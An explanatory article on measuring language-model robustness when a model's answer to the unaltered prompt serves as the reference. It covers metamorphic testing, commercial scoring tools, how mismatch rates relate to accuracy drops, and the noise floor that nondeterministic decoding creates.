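# Using a model's own answer to the clean prompt as ground truth when measuring robustness

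## What does it mean to use a model's own answer as the reference?

A language model is robust to the extent that its answers stay the same, or equally good, when the wording of a prompt changes but the request doesn't. People mistype, leave out punctuation and phrase the same question in different ways, and developers who put a model into a product want to know how much this affects its answers. A common way to measure the effect is to give the model a question as written and again with a small alteration, then compare the two answers, treating the first as correct.

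LatticeFlow AI's *Text Robustness*, the documentation of a commercial test for chatbots, gives the example of a model that answers "What is the boiling point of water in Celsius?" with 100 degrees. When the question is misspelled as "Wat is the boyling poit of watter in celcious?", the model replies that it is not sure what "boyling poit" means and asks for a rephrasing. The second answer scores 0.0, on a scale where 1.0 means that the two answers agree in substance. The test compares the answers only with each other, so scoring them doesn't require knowing the correct boiling point. In a related example, the model answers a correctly spelled paraphrase with 212 degrees Celsius. This answer is false, but it scores 0.0 because it contradicts the first one. If the model had answered 212 both times, the score would have been 1.0.

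### The terms and the procedure

The *clean prompt* is the original prompt. A *perturbed prompt* is a version of it altered in a way meant to leave the task unchanged, for instance with a typo, a paraphrase or a new format. The model's responses to the two are the *clean answer* and the *perturbed answer*. A *reference* is what a tester compares an answer with to score it. Benchmarks usually use a *label* as the reference, which is a correct answer established independently of the model under test. Here, the clean answer replaces the label. The *comparator* is the rule or program that decides whether two answers count as the same. It can be as simple as a check for identical strings or as complex as a second language model acting as judge.

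The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt.
2. Store the clean answer as the reference.
3. Make one or more perturbed prompts, by program (typos, letter case, stray spaces) or with a language model (paraphrases).
4. Run the model on each perturbed prompt.
5. Pass each perturbed answer, together with the stored clean answer, to the comparator.
6. Average the comparator's verdicts.

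When the verdict is either "same" or "different", the average gives the *mismatch rate*, the share of prompts for which the comparator marks the clean and perturbed answers as different. Many papers call it the flip rate. Some tools report its complement, the share of pairs that agree, so whether a high number is good depends on which measure a report uses.

A tester who has labels can also use the same prompts to compute the *accuracy drop*, which is accuracy on the clean prompts minus accuracy on the perturbed prompts, both scored against the labels. Labels also let the tester distinguish a *harmful change*, where the clean answer is right and the perturbed answer is wrong, from a *repair*, where the reverse is true. Repairs offset harmful changes in the accuracy drop, whereas the mismatch rate counts both. A strict comparator also counts *harmless variation*, where the answers differ but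 both are acceptable, as a mismatch.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so running the same prompt twice may produce different answers. The *noise floor* is the mismatch rate between two runs of the same clean prompt. The six steps above do not include a second run of the clean prompt.

### Why testers do without labels

Testers use a model's own answer as the reference mainly because labelling is expensive. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, a column for software engineers, points out that language models are sensitive to phrasing and that their failures can be sparse and subtle. A tester who wants to be confident in a model may therefore have to try millions of inputs, and hiring enough people to label them is often not feasible. Labels are also scarcer now because many companies no longer train their own models. A team that trained its own classifier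 had to collect labelled examples and could keep some back for testing, whereas a team that writes a prompt for a ready-made model never collects any. Public benchmarks have labels, but they seldom match the inputs a particular product receives.

Paying for human labels would not fully solve the problem for open-ended tasks. A request for a letter or an explanation has many good answers, and Terragni notes that human labellers may not agree on what a correct one looks like. By contrast, a single run of the model on any clean prompt produces a reference answer.

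### The origin in software testing

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They call whatever tells them the correct output for a given input an *oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* describes how testing methods generally assumed an oracle was available, although in practice the tester often has none. If a program computes something too laborious to work out by other means, the tester has nothing to check its output against.

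Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round this. The tester takes an input the program has already run on, derives further inputs from it, and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations, where swapping two equations must not change the solution. They run a faulty version on three equations in three unknowns, and it returns (0, 0, 1/3), which substitution confirms is correct. After the second and third equations are swapped, the same program reports that no solution exists. A tester who checked only the first output against the truth would have passed the program, so comparing related runs can catch faults that checking the original output against a correct answer misses.

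Their shortest-path example is closer to the problem that language poses. In a network whose links run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The routes may differ, because two routes can tie, so Chen and colleagues require only the distances to match. Anyone who picks a comparator for a language model must likewise decide which features of an answer have to stay the same after the alteration and which may vary, usually with much less mathematics to guide them.

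A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the output should respond to a given change of input. Terragni writes its general form as R_i ⇒ R_o, meaning that if the inputs stand in relation R_i, the outputs must stand in relation R_o. "A paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged" is one example, and the mismatch rate is the share of tests in which the comparator detects a violation of it. The same relation can be used for any number of tests. Terragni's group implemented 36 relations for language tasks and used them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes-2.

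In 1998, Chen and colleagues compared two runs of the shortest-path program without treating either as the reference. If the distances disagreed, at least one was wrong, and it could be either. Current robustness scores use the clean answer as the reference and count any disagreement against the perturbed answer. In that respect they are more like what programmers call a characterization test, in which a programmer records what an old program currently outputs, whether or not it is correct, and checks later versions against that record to catch unintended changes.

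### What the tools do

Weights & Biases' *AI guardrails*, a guide to the robustness scorer in the company's Weave library, describes the substitution most explicitly. The scorer compares outputs with a correct reference when labels are available, and otherwise falls back on the output for the original input as a "proxy ground truth". The company also warns that stable answers mean little if they are incorrect, and its demonstration, which compares GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini on 50 English prompts, uses labels from a human-annotated dataset.

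Amazon's open-source evaluation library, presented in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024), also makes the reference depend on the task. For classification, summarization and question answering, it measures "semantic robustness" by how much a score computed against labels changes when typos are added to the prompt. For open-ended generation, it measures how much the output itself changes, using *word error rate*, roughly the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. A lack of labels does not fully explain this difference, because one of the prompt collections for the open-ended test is T-REx, a set of facts from Wikipedia, and the library's separate test of factual knowledge scores T-REx prompts such as "Berlin is the capital of" against reference answers.

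Amazon's products also use both kinds of reference. According to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, the service makes about five perturbed versions of each prompt. For general text generation, it reports a robustness score based on word error rate, where lower is better. For labelled tasks, it reports the change in the task score as a percentage of the clean score. AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs*, which covers SageMaker AI, gives the absolute difference for labelled tasks instead. A fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore appears as 25 per cent in Bedrock and 0.2 in SageMaker AI. Someone who finds "semantic robustness" in an Amazon report needs to know the task type to tell whether the reference was a label or the model's own answer.

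IBM and LatticeFlow AI both define robustness as agreement with the model's answer to the clean prompt. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) samples records from the test data, generates several perturbed versions of each, and compares the responses with the original response. It samples five records by default, though users can raise the number. At the default setting, the score depends on only five clean answers, however many perturbed versions there are, so one odd clean answer affects about a fifth of the comparisons.

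A more basic problem with the IBM page is that its formula contradicts its explanation. The printed formula divides the number of perturbations that cause different responses by the total number of perturbations. This is a mismatch rate, so a model that changed its answer every time would score 1.0. Yet according to the text below the formula, a score close to 1.0 indicates a robust model with stable responses. IBM presumably means one minus the printed ratio, but a user who has only this page cannot be sure whether a high score indicates robustness.

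LatticeFlow AI uses a judge model to compare a model's answers to perturbed questions with its answers to the clean ones, and reports the share that are equivalent. The base questions come from a question-answering dataset. Such datasets normally include a correct answer to each question, but the published procedure doesn't use them. The company's stated motive is that the surface form of a question should not affect the correctness or completeness of the reply, but the procedure measures only whether the answers are equivalent. It is also unclear how partial matches count, because the judge can award them 0.5 while the headline score is the fraction of answers that are equivalent. If six out of ten perturbed answers match fully and four match in part, the score is 0.6 if only full matches count and 0.8 if the judge's scores are averaged.

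H2O Eval Studio, a testing product for language models and document-search systems, compares scores for the clean and perturbed answers rather than the answers themselves. H2O.ai's *Perturbations* begins by saying that a significant change in the output means the model is not robust. In its detailed steps, though, an evaluator scores each answer, for example for hallucination, and the software checks whether the two scores lie on opposite sides of a threshold. H2O.ai calls this a "flip", which is a narrower meaning than the word has in "flip rate". With a threshold of 0.75, a hallucination score that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 is a flip. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is also a flip, and the report lists it as a robustness problem even though the evaluator rated the perturbed answer as better. A change from 0.1 to 0.7 is not reported, because both scores are below the threshold.

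### The performance drop rate

Amazon's percentage for labelled tasks is a version of a widely used formula, the performance drop rate:

performance drop rate = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

The perturbed score is the mean over all perturbed versions of a prompt. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) credit the drop rate to Zhu and colleagues (2023), who used it for deliberate attacks on prompts, and explain why it works poorly for ordinary typos and paraphrases. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5 per cent, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives minus 700 per cent, so a few improvements can dominate an average. If the clean answer is wrong and some perturbed answers are right, the formula divides by zero. Studies then leave the prompt out, which can bias the result.

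All of that presupposes labels. Now let the clean answer be its own reference. Its score is the result of comparing a text with itself: the strings are identical, and the cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness in meaning, is 1. The clean score is therefore 1 for every prompt and every model, whatever the answer happened to be. The formula shrinks to

performance drop rate = 1 − perturbed score

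and with a same-or-different comparator this is just the mismatch rate. The perturbed score can equal 1 or fall below it. It can never exceed 1, because no answer can resemble the clean answer more closely than the clean answer resembles itself.

Weights & Biases dropped the performance drop rate from Weave on much the same grounds as Ackerman and colleagues: the asymmetry, the division by zero and the negative values. With the clean score at 1, none of these can occur. For exact matching, Weave uses Cohen's h instead, a statistic for the difference between two proportions, which in its rescaled form is

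|h| = (2/π) · |arcsin √(perturbed score) − arcsin √(clean score)|

This treats gains and losses equally when there are labels. Without labels there are no gains, and for a single prompt h only rescales the mismatch rate: if 20 per cent of the perturbed answers differ, h is 0.295, which is a medium effect in Weave's table. For free text, Weave uses a related statistic, Cohen's d, and reports whether the perturbations lowered or raised the similarity to the reference. The company expects a rise to be rare, but it is impossible when the reference is the clean answer.

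An example from Ackerman and colleagues shows how the choice of reference changes the score for the same answers. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat a passage on calculus and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes. They then tried five perturbed versions of the question. The model again answered yes when the question had extra spaces and when it was paraphrased in two ways. It answered no when the question began with a capital letter and had no question mark, and when the whole question was in capitals. Scored against the label, the clean answer gets 0 and the perturbed answers average 0.4, so performance has improved and the drop rate is undefined. Scored against the model's clean answer, the clean answer gets 1 and the perturbed answers average 0.6, a drop of 40 per cent caused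 by the two correct answers.

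## What does a mismatch between the two answers prove?

Each of the two answers can be right or wrong, and the two can match or differ. If the comparator works correctly, a right answer never matches a wrong one, so a pair of prompts has six possible outcomes. The table divides 10,000 pairs among these outcomes, using invented numbers to show how much the usual summary figures can differ.

| Outcome | Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Comparator's verdict | Pairs |
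|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right and the same | right | right | match | 5,600 |
| Both right but different (harmless variation) | right | right | mismatch | 1,200 |
| Harmful change | right | wrong | mismatch | 700 |
| Repair | wrong | right | mismatch | 500 |
| Both wrong and the same | wrong | wrong | match | 1,100 |
| Both wrong and different | wrong | wrong | mismatch | 900 |

The model answers 7,500 clean prompts correctly (5,600 + 1,200 + 700) and 7,300 perturbed ones (5,600 + 1,200 + 500). Its accuracy falls from 75 to 73 per cent, so the accuracy drop is 2 points. The comparator finds a mismatch in 3,300 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 33 per cent. The alterations changed 7 per cent of the model's answers from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, so treating the mismatch rate as a failure rate would greatly overstate the harm.

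Only 700 of the 3,300 mismatches (21 per cent) are harmful changes. A match doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the model gave the same wrong answer twice in 1,100 of the 6,700 matching pairs (16 per cent).

### Where the gap comes from

Let D be the share of pairs that are both right but different, H the share of harmful changes, R the share of repairs and W the share that are both wrong and different. All four are mismatches, but only H and R affect accuracy, and they pull in opposite directions:

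accuracy drop = H − R

mismatch rate = D + H + R + W

Subtracting the accuracy drop from the mismatch rate gives

mismatch rate − accuracy drop = D + 2R + W

In the example, the left side is 33 − 2 = 31 points, and the right side is 12 + (2 × 5) + 9 = 31. Repairs count twice because each one raises the mismatch rate and lowers the accuracy drop. Harmful changes add equally to both figures, so they don't contribute to the gap. The identity also holds for averages over several perturbed versions of each prompt, because every pair still falls into one of the six groups.

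A yes/no question has one right and one wrong answer, so D and W are both zero and the whole gap consists of repairs. The mismatch rate and the accuracy drop are then enough to calculate H and R exactly. H is half their sum, and R is half their difference. For open-ended tasks, the two figures give only a range for H, from the accuracy drop to half the sum. In the example, that range is 2 to 17.5 per cent of pairs, and the true share of harmful changes is 7 per cent.

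The same cancelling occurs in real tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewords the options of multiple-choice questions and counts how the model's choices change. In English, 149 answers go from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. The net loss of 47 answers lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, which implies a test of about 2,500 questions. Roughly 10 per cent of the answers therefore changed between right and wrong, about five times the drop in accuracy. The paper attributes the direction of the net change to how well the original wording suited the model. Several correct English options were short, common phrases, and rewording took that advantage away. The translated Spanish options were wordier and less idiomatic, so rewording them helped more often.

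In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that overlapped too much with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the dataset, had the same meaning. The models generated their answers without random sampling. Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy by majority verdict across the wordings was 0.5 points higher than on the original wording, but the majority verdict differed from the original verdict on 16.5 per cent of the questions.

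This mismatch rate is narrower than the one defined here. On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compare grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) rather than the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers count as a match. Their rate still includes more than changes between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5 is right on 9.1 per cent in the original wording and on 6.8 per cent by majority verdict. Harmful changes and repairs can therefore account for at most 15.9 points, the sum of those two figures, of the 21.8 per cent mismatch rate. At least 5.9 points must come from questions on which the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. The paper's abstract describes the mismatches as models alternating between correct and incorrect answers, which does not fit these cases.

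### What a low mismatch rate guarantees

The comparison does establish one thing firmly. Accuracy can change only through pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and every such pair is a mismatch. Hence

|accuracy drop| = |H − R| ≤ H + R ≤ mismatch rate

Altering the prompts cannot raise or lower a model's accuracy by more than the mismatch rate, and a tester can work out this limit without labels. The limit is nearly useless at a mismatch rate of 33 per cent but strong at 1 per cent, where the alterations changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, whatever it was on the clean prompts.

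*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves a version of this bound for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. The model answers each question several times, with every option moved one place along each time until it has stood in every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. If the choice never changes, the model is right in every order or wrong in every order. Accuracy can therefore differ between any two of these orders by no more than the flip rate.

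The bound holds only if the comparator never matches a right answer with a wrong one and the two prompts have the same correct answers. A comparator that overlooked every difference in the 10,000 pairs would report a mismatch rate of zero while accuracy fell by 2 points. If a paraphrase loses the word "not", a model that repeats its correct answer to the clean prompt is now wrong, but the comparison still counts a match. Reordered options meet both conditions by construction, because the comparison uses the text of the chosen options and the correct option stays correct in any position. With free text, the tester has to establish that both conditions hold.

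When each question has exactly one correct answer, D is zero and every mismatch contains at least one wrong answer. Average accuracy over the clean and perturbed prompts is therefore at most 1 − (mismatch rate / 2). With a mismatch rate of 20 per cent, for example, average accuracy is at most 90 per cent. Ok and colleagues generalise this to any number K of orders, where the flip rate is at most K times the share of wrong answers.

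There is no corresponding lower limit, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a mismatch rate of zero. In practice, stable models tend to be accurate. Ok and colleagues find a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across 41 models and 12 benchmarks. But lowering the flip rate won't necessarily raise accuracy by as much. They also tested a remedy that presents the options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities the model assigns to each option, and picks the option with the largest product. It made the answers stable on about a third of the questions where they had flipped, but for some of these the stable answer was wrong.

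### What follows when a relation fails

The bound applies to a whole set of prompts, but metamorphic testing also supports a conclusion about a single pair. A mismatch means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, provided that both prompts are requests for the same thing, only one answer is correct, and the comparator judged the answers properly. If both answers were correct, they would be the same, and the comparator would have reported a match.

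As in the shortest-path example, a mismatch does not show which answer is wrong. The change to the prompt could have made a correct answer wrong, made a wrong answer correct, or replaced one wrong answer with another. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge from outside the comparison.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, which describes their testing tool of the same name, give an example in which that knowledge is hard to apply. The input contains the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", followed by a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the information given and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer. GPT-4o replied "unknown", but when the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o replied "cirque". Cho and colleagues consider "cirque" wrong, arguing that cirques form glaciers and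 glaciers do not form cirques. Glaciers do carve cirques, but "unknown" is still the better answer because the sentence does not mention this and the prompt rules out outside knowledge. The tool could detect the mismatch without this reasoning, but deciding which answer was wrong required it.

A tester who scores against the clean answer skips that step and always faults the perturbed answer. In the invented example, 1,200 of the mismatches are harmless variations, which could not occur if each question had only one correct answer. Of the other 2,100, the perturbed answer is wrong in 1,600 and the clean answer in 1,400, with both wrong in 900. Always faulting the perturbed answer would be correct for 76 per cent of these pairs, only slightly better than the 67 per cent for always faulting the clean answer. The convention also counts repairs as failures, as in the real case of the calculus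 question on which Llama 2 gave a wrong clean answer and two correct perturbed ones.

When a prompt has several perturbed versions, the choice of reference also changes the score. Suppose a model receives a question in six wordings, the original and five paraphrases, and five of its six answers agree. If the odd answer came from a paraphrase, the mismatch rate for that question is 20 per cent. If it came from the original, the rate is 100 per cent. Comparing every answer with every other gives 33 per cent in both cases, because 5 of the 15 pairs disagree.

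*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes/no questions about medical images, includes a check of this kind. Its flip rate counts a question if the answer to any paraphrase differs from the answer to the original. On a subset of 500 questions, this rate correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the share of paraphrase pairs that disagreed, and both measures ranked the models in the same order. This result offers limited reassurance about an average mismatch rate, because the flip rate does not depend on which wording the tester treats as the original. If a set of yes/no answers contains any disagreement, at least one answer must differ from the original's, whichever wording that is. The average in the six-wordings example depends heavily on that choice.

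### How often a violation is a real fault

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) carried out the largest check of this logic on language models. They screened 1,024 papers, kept the 44 that spelled out metamorphic relations for language software, and extracted 191 distinct relations. Their public list, *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, groups the relations by task, with 32 for sentiment analysis, 25 for answering questions without a supporting text and 24 for translation. Most of the 191 require the output to stay equivalent. The next most common type requires it to differ, for example after the tester replaces a word with its opposite.

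For the roughly 560,000 tests that Terragni describes, Cho and colleagues built 36 of the relations into LLMORPH. Besides GPT-4, they tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an open model derived from Mixtral. All three are old now, and current models may well produce different rates. The inputs came from labelled datasets for four tasks:

- question answering about a given passage;
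- natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- sentiment analysis, where the model gives a numerical score for how positive a text is;
- relation extraction, where the model names the relation between two people or things in a text.

The tool changed only the input text, not the instructions. For free-text answers, the comparator converted both answers into numerical representations of their meaning and counted them as equivalent if their similarity was at least 0.8.

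On average, 18 per cent of the tests ended in a violation: 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for Llama and 21 per cent for Hermes. The differences between relations were larger. Changing the capitalisation of the question led to violations in 10 per cent of tests, adding spaces in 12 per cent, paraphrasing in 17 per cent and introducing keyboard mistakes in 21 per cent.

The overall average combines mismatches with other failures, because some relations require the answer to change. For instance, when the tool removes the keywords from a text, the answer should change, and in the 39 per cent of tests that failed, it did not change enough. The highest rate, 80 per cent, is for a relation that swaps two entities and requires the model to reverse the relationship between them, for example from "parent of" to "child of".

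To find out how many violations were real faults, the three researchers randomly picked three from each combination of model, task and relation and divided them among themselves to inspect. They judged 62 per cent to be real faults. Each combination contributed about equally to the sample, however many violations it had produced, so this figure describes a typical combination rather than all violations. Multiplying it by the 18 per cent failure rate gives a rough estimate that about 11 per cent of all tests exposed a real fault.

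The number of inspected violations is uncertain. The paper's results section twice gives 967, but its introduction, the later LLMORPH paper and Terragni's column give 937. Either number is consistent with the sampling plan, which allows at most 972 violations (three for each of three models on 108 combinations of task and relation). The higher number is more likely to be correct because it appears with the description of the sampling. The discrepancy matters little, since leaving out 30 cases could change the 62 per cent by about two points at most.

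#### Why 38 per cent were false alarms

Most of the false alarms arose because one of the three premises failed. The most common cause was an alteration that changed too much, or too little where the relation required a difference. One misspelling turned "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" into "apitpul", which a model could reasonably misread. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the task while leaving the text readable. "The movie was superb" may deserve a higher sentiment score than "The movie was great", but replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer.

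The comparator caused many of the other false alarms. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms occurred because it did not treat "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent. In relation extraction, 24 per cent occurred because more than one answer was correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that answers "son" the first time and "successor" the second is right both times.

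These causes explain the differences between tasks. Question answering and relation extraction gave the most trouble because their answers are free text. Natural language inference had no comparison problems, since the model chooses among three fixed outputs and a check for identical strings is enough. Sentiment scores were also easy to compare because they are numbers. The LLMORPH paper reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of translation systems and other language software had reported 0 to 57 per cent, so false alarms on this scale are not unique to language models. Cho and colleagues note that violations found by inserting words or changing capitalisation were usually real across several tasks.

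Repeating a failed test does little to separate real faults from false alarms, because both vary from run to run. Only 21 per cent of the real faults and 23 per cent of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

#### How the method compares with labels

The datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each clean answer was correct. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because they are rounded.

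| | Clean answer right | Clean answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation fails | about 11% | about 10% |

The clean answer was wrong in nearly half of the violations (10 of 21) and about a third of the passes (27 of 80). The share among passes is twice that in the invented example. For GPT-4 alone, the clean answer was wrong in a third of the violations and a quarter of the passes. The labels make the clean answers look worse than they were, because the relation-extraction dataset lists several valid relations for each text and the researchers picked one at random as the label. A model that named another valid relation was marked wrong.

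Even with that allowance, the relation failed in only 10 of the 37 tests (about 27 per cent) where the clean answer was wrong, so the comparison missed most of these errors. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the original input wrong often gets the altered one wrong in a similar way, so the relation still holds.

They also conclude that metamorphic testing finds faults that labelled testing misses, citing the 11 per cent of tests in which the relation failed although the clean answer was right. This figure includes the false alarms. It also depends on their decision to score only the clean answers against the labels. When a relation requires the answer to stay the same, the label for the clean prompt also applies to the perturbed one. Scoring both answers against that label would have caught the harmful changes too, and would have shown which answer was wrong. The remaining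 advantage of metamorphic testing is its lower cost.

Cho and colleagues propose using the tool to decide which inputs are worth labelling. It would run on a large set of unlabelled inputs, and people would label only those on which a relation failed. They would then be working on pairs in which at least one answer is probably wrong, but they would miss the inputs on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

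## How often would the answer change if the prompt did not?

Repeated runs by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni suggested that some mismatches in a robustness test would occur even without altering the prompt. A tester can measure this noise floor by running each clean prompt twice. It can be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the model, its settings and how the answers are compared.

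### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Once two runs draw different tokens, each continues from its own text, so one early difference can change the answer.

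Temperature 0 often doesn't remove all variation between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025): adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's token probabilities come from a huge number of such sums, so if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

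Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of addition changes between runs because of changes in the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The usual explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab rejects this because the programs that compute a model's output normally add in a fixed order, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives identical results.

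Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct. When the lab switched to programs that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, but customers of a commercial service can use such a mode only if the provider offers it.

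The number format also affects how often the answer changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state while it writes. Changing the batch size altered none of the probes' verdicts when the software stored numbers in 32 bits. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, it altered 3.6 per cent of verdicts by the twentieth generated token. Nearly all of these changes occurred where the text itself had diverged. The published rates imply that the text had diverged in about a quarter of cases by that point.

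Rounding has the most effect when a model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes and finds that they barely vary when close to 0 or 1, but vary significantly between 0.2 and 0.8.

### How large the variation is

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules, conditions and instructions in a prompt, and sent each identical request two to five times. The overlap between two runs (items on both lists, divided by items on either) averaged 0.96 for the most consistent model and 0.39 for the least. In 72 per cent of the 127 model-prompt combinations, the runs did not all list the same items. The task should have been easy, because most of it was copying items that the prompt had already marked. On 19 real prompts without such marks, the average overlap across 11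 models was 0.22, and different names for the same items explained little of the disagreement.

A tester therefore can't use one model's noise floor for another, even within a family. On the same 18 prompts, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 0.39 and the 20-billion version averaged 0.77. The tester also can't count on measuring the floor later, because providers withdrew four of Sarkar's eight models within ten weeks.

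Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared repeated prompts with altered ones, running each 20 or 30 times. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was 24 per cent of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57 per cent when its wording changed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 9 and 27 per cent. At temperature 0.7, the figure was about 99 per cent for both models even when the prompt stayed the same, so checking for identical strings can show almost no effect from altering it.

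These figures come from two small models. They give distinct answers as a share of all answers, not mismatch rates, so thirty identical answers would still score 3 per cent. It is unclear why the Llama model's answers varied. Nicholson ran it locally with fixed random seeds and one request at a time, and on Thinking Machines Lab's account, its answers should have been identical.

Some providers do not let users set the temperature to 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this restriction for GPT-5 and describes three identical runs in which the model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate barely changed, with about 96 per cent of the cases valid each time, but the number of valid cases varied between runs for 10 of the requirements.

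### The arithmetic of the noise floor

Suppose the comparator sorts a model's possible answers to a prompt into groups with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Two independent runs both land in group i with probability pᵢ², so

noise floor = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If the answer probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the floor is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. A model that gives the same answer four times out of five still produces a mismatch in about a third of reruns, because the stored clean answer is itself a random draw. In 80 per cent of cases the stored answer is the common one, and 20 per cent of later runs differ from it. In the other 20 per cent it is one of the rare answers, and 90 per cent of later runs differ from it. The total is 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34.

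The floor also depends on the comparator. In the Feynman experiment, no text had a probability above about 0.078. The chance that two runs produce identical text is the sum of the squared probabilities, which can't exceed the largest probability, so an exact string match would fail in at least 92 per cent of reruns. A comparator that checked only the birthplace and accepted both phrasings would find no mismatches at that point. The floor is only useful if the tester measures it with the same comparator and settings as the main test.

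Now let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities of the same groups for the perturbed prompt. The expected mismatch rate between the two prompts is 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves the excess mismatch:

excess = (1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ) − ½[(1 − Σ pᵢ²) + (1 − Σ qᵢ²)]

= ½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ)

= ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

This is half the squared distance between the two answer distributions. It is zero if the alteration left the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise, although an estimate from a few runs can be negative. Because the identity holds for every prompt, it also holds for averages over many prompts. The identity requires a comparator that sorts answers into separate groups. If a similarity threshold matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, the identity is only approximate.

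Running only the clean prompt twice and subtracting the rate at which its answers differ can be misleading. The table gives the results in percentage points for four invented cases.

| Clean probabilities | Perturbed probabilities | Mismatch | Clean floor | Perturbed floor | Mismatch minus clean floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
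| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 20 | 34 | 0 | −14 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 34 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

In the second row, the perturbed prompt always yields the first answer. Subtracting the clean prompt's floor of 34 per cent from the mismatch rate of 20 per cent gives −14, which is meaningless. Reversing the prompts gives +20, although the distance between the distributions is the same. In the last row, the clean prompt is equally likely to yield either of two answers and the perturbed prompt always yields the same one, yet the subtraction gives zero. To avoid these errors, the tester also has to run the perturbed prompt twice, which means at least four calls per pair of prompts instead of two.

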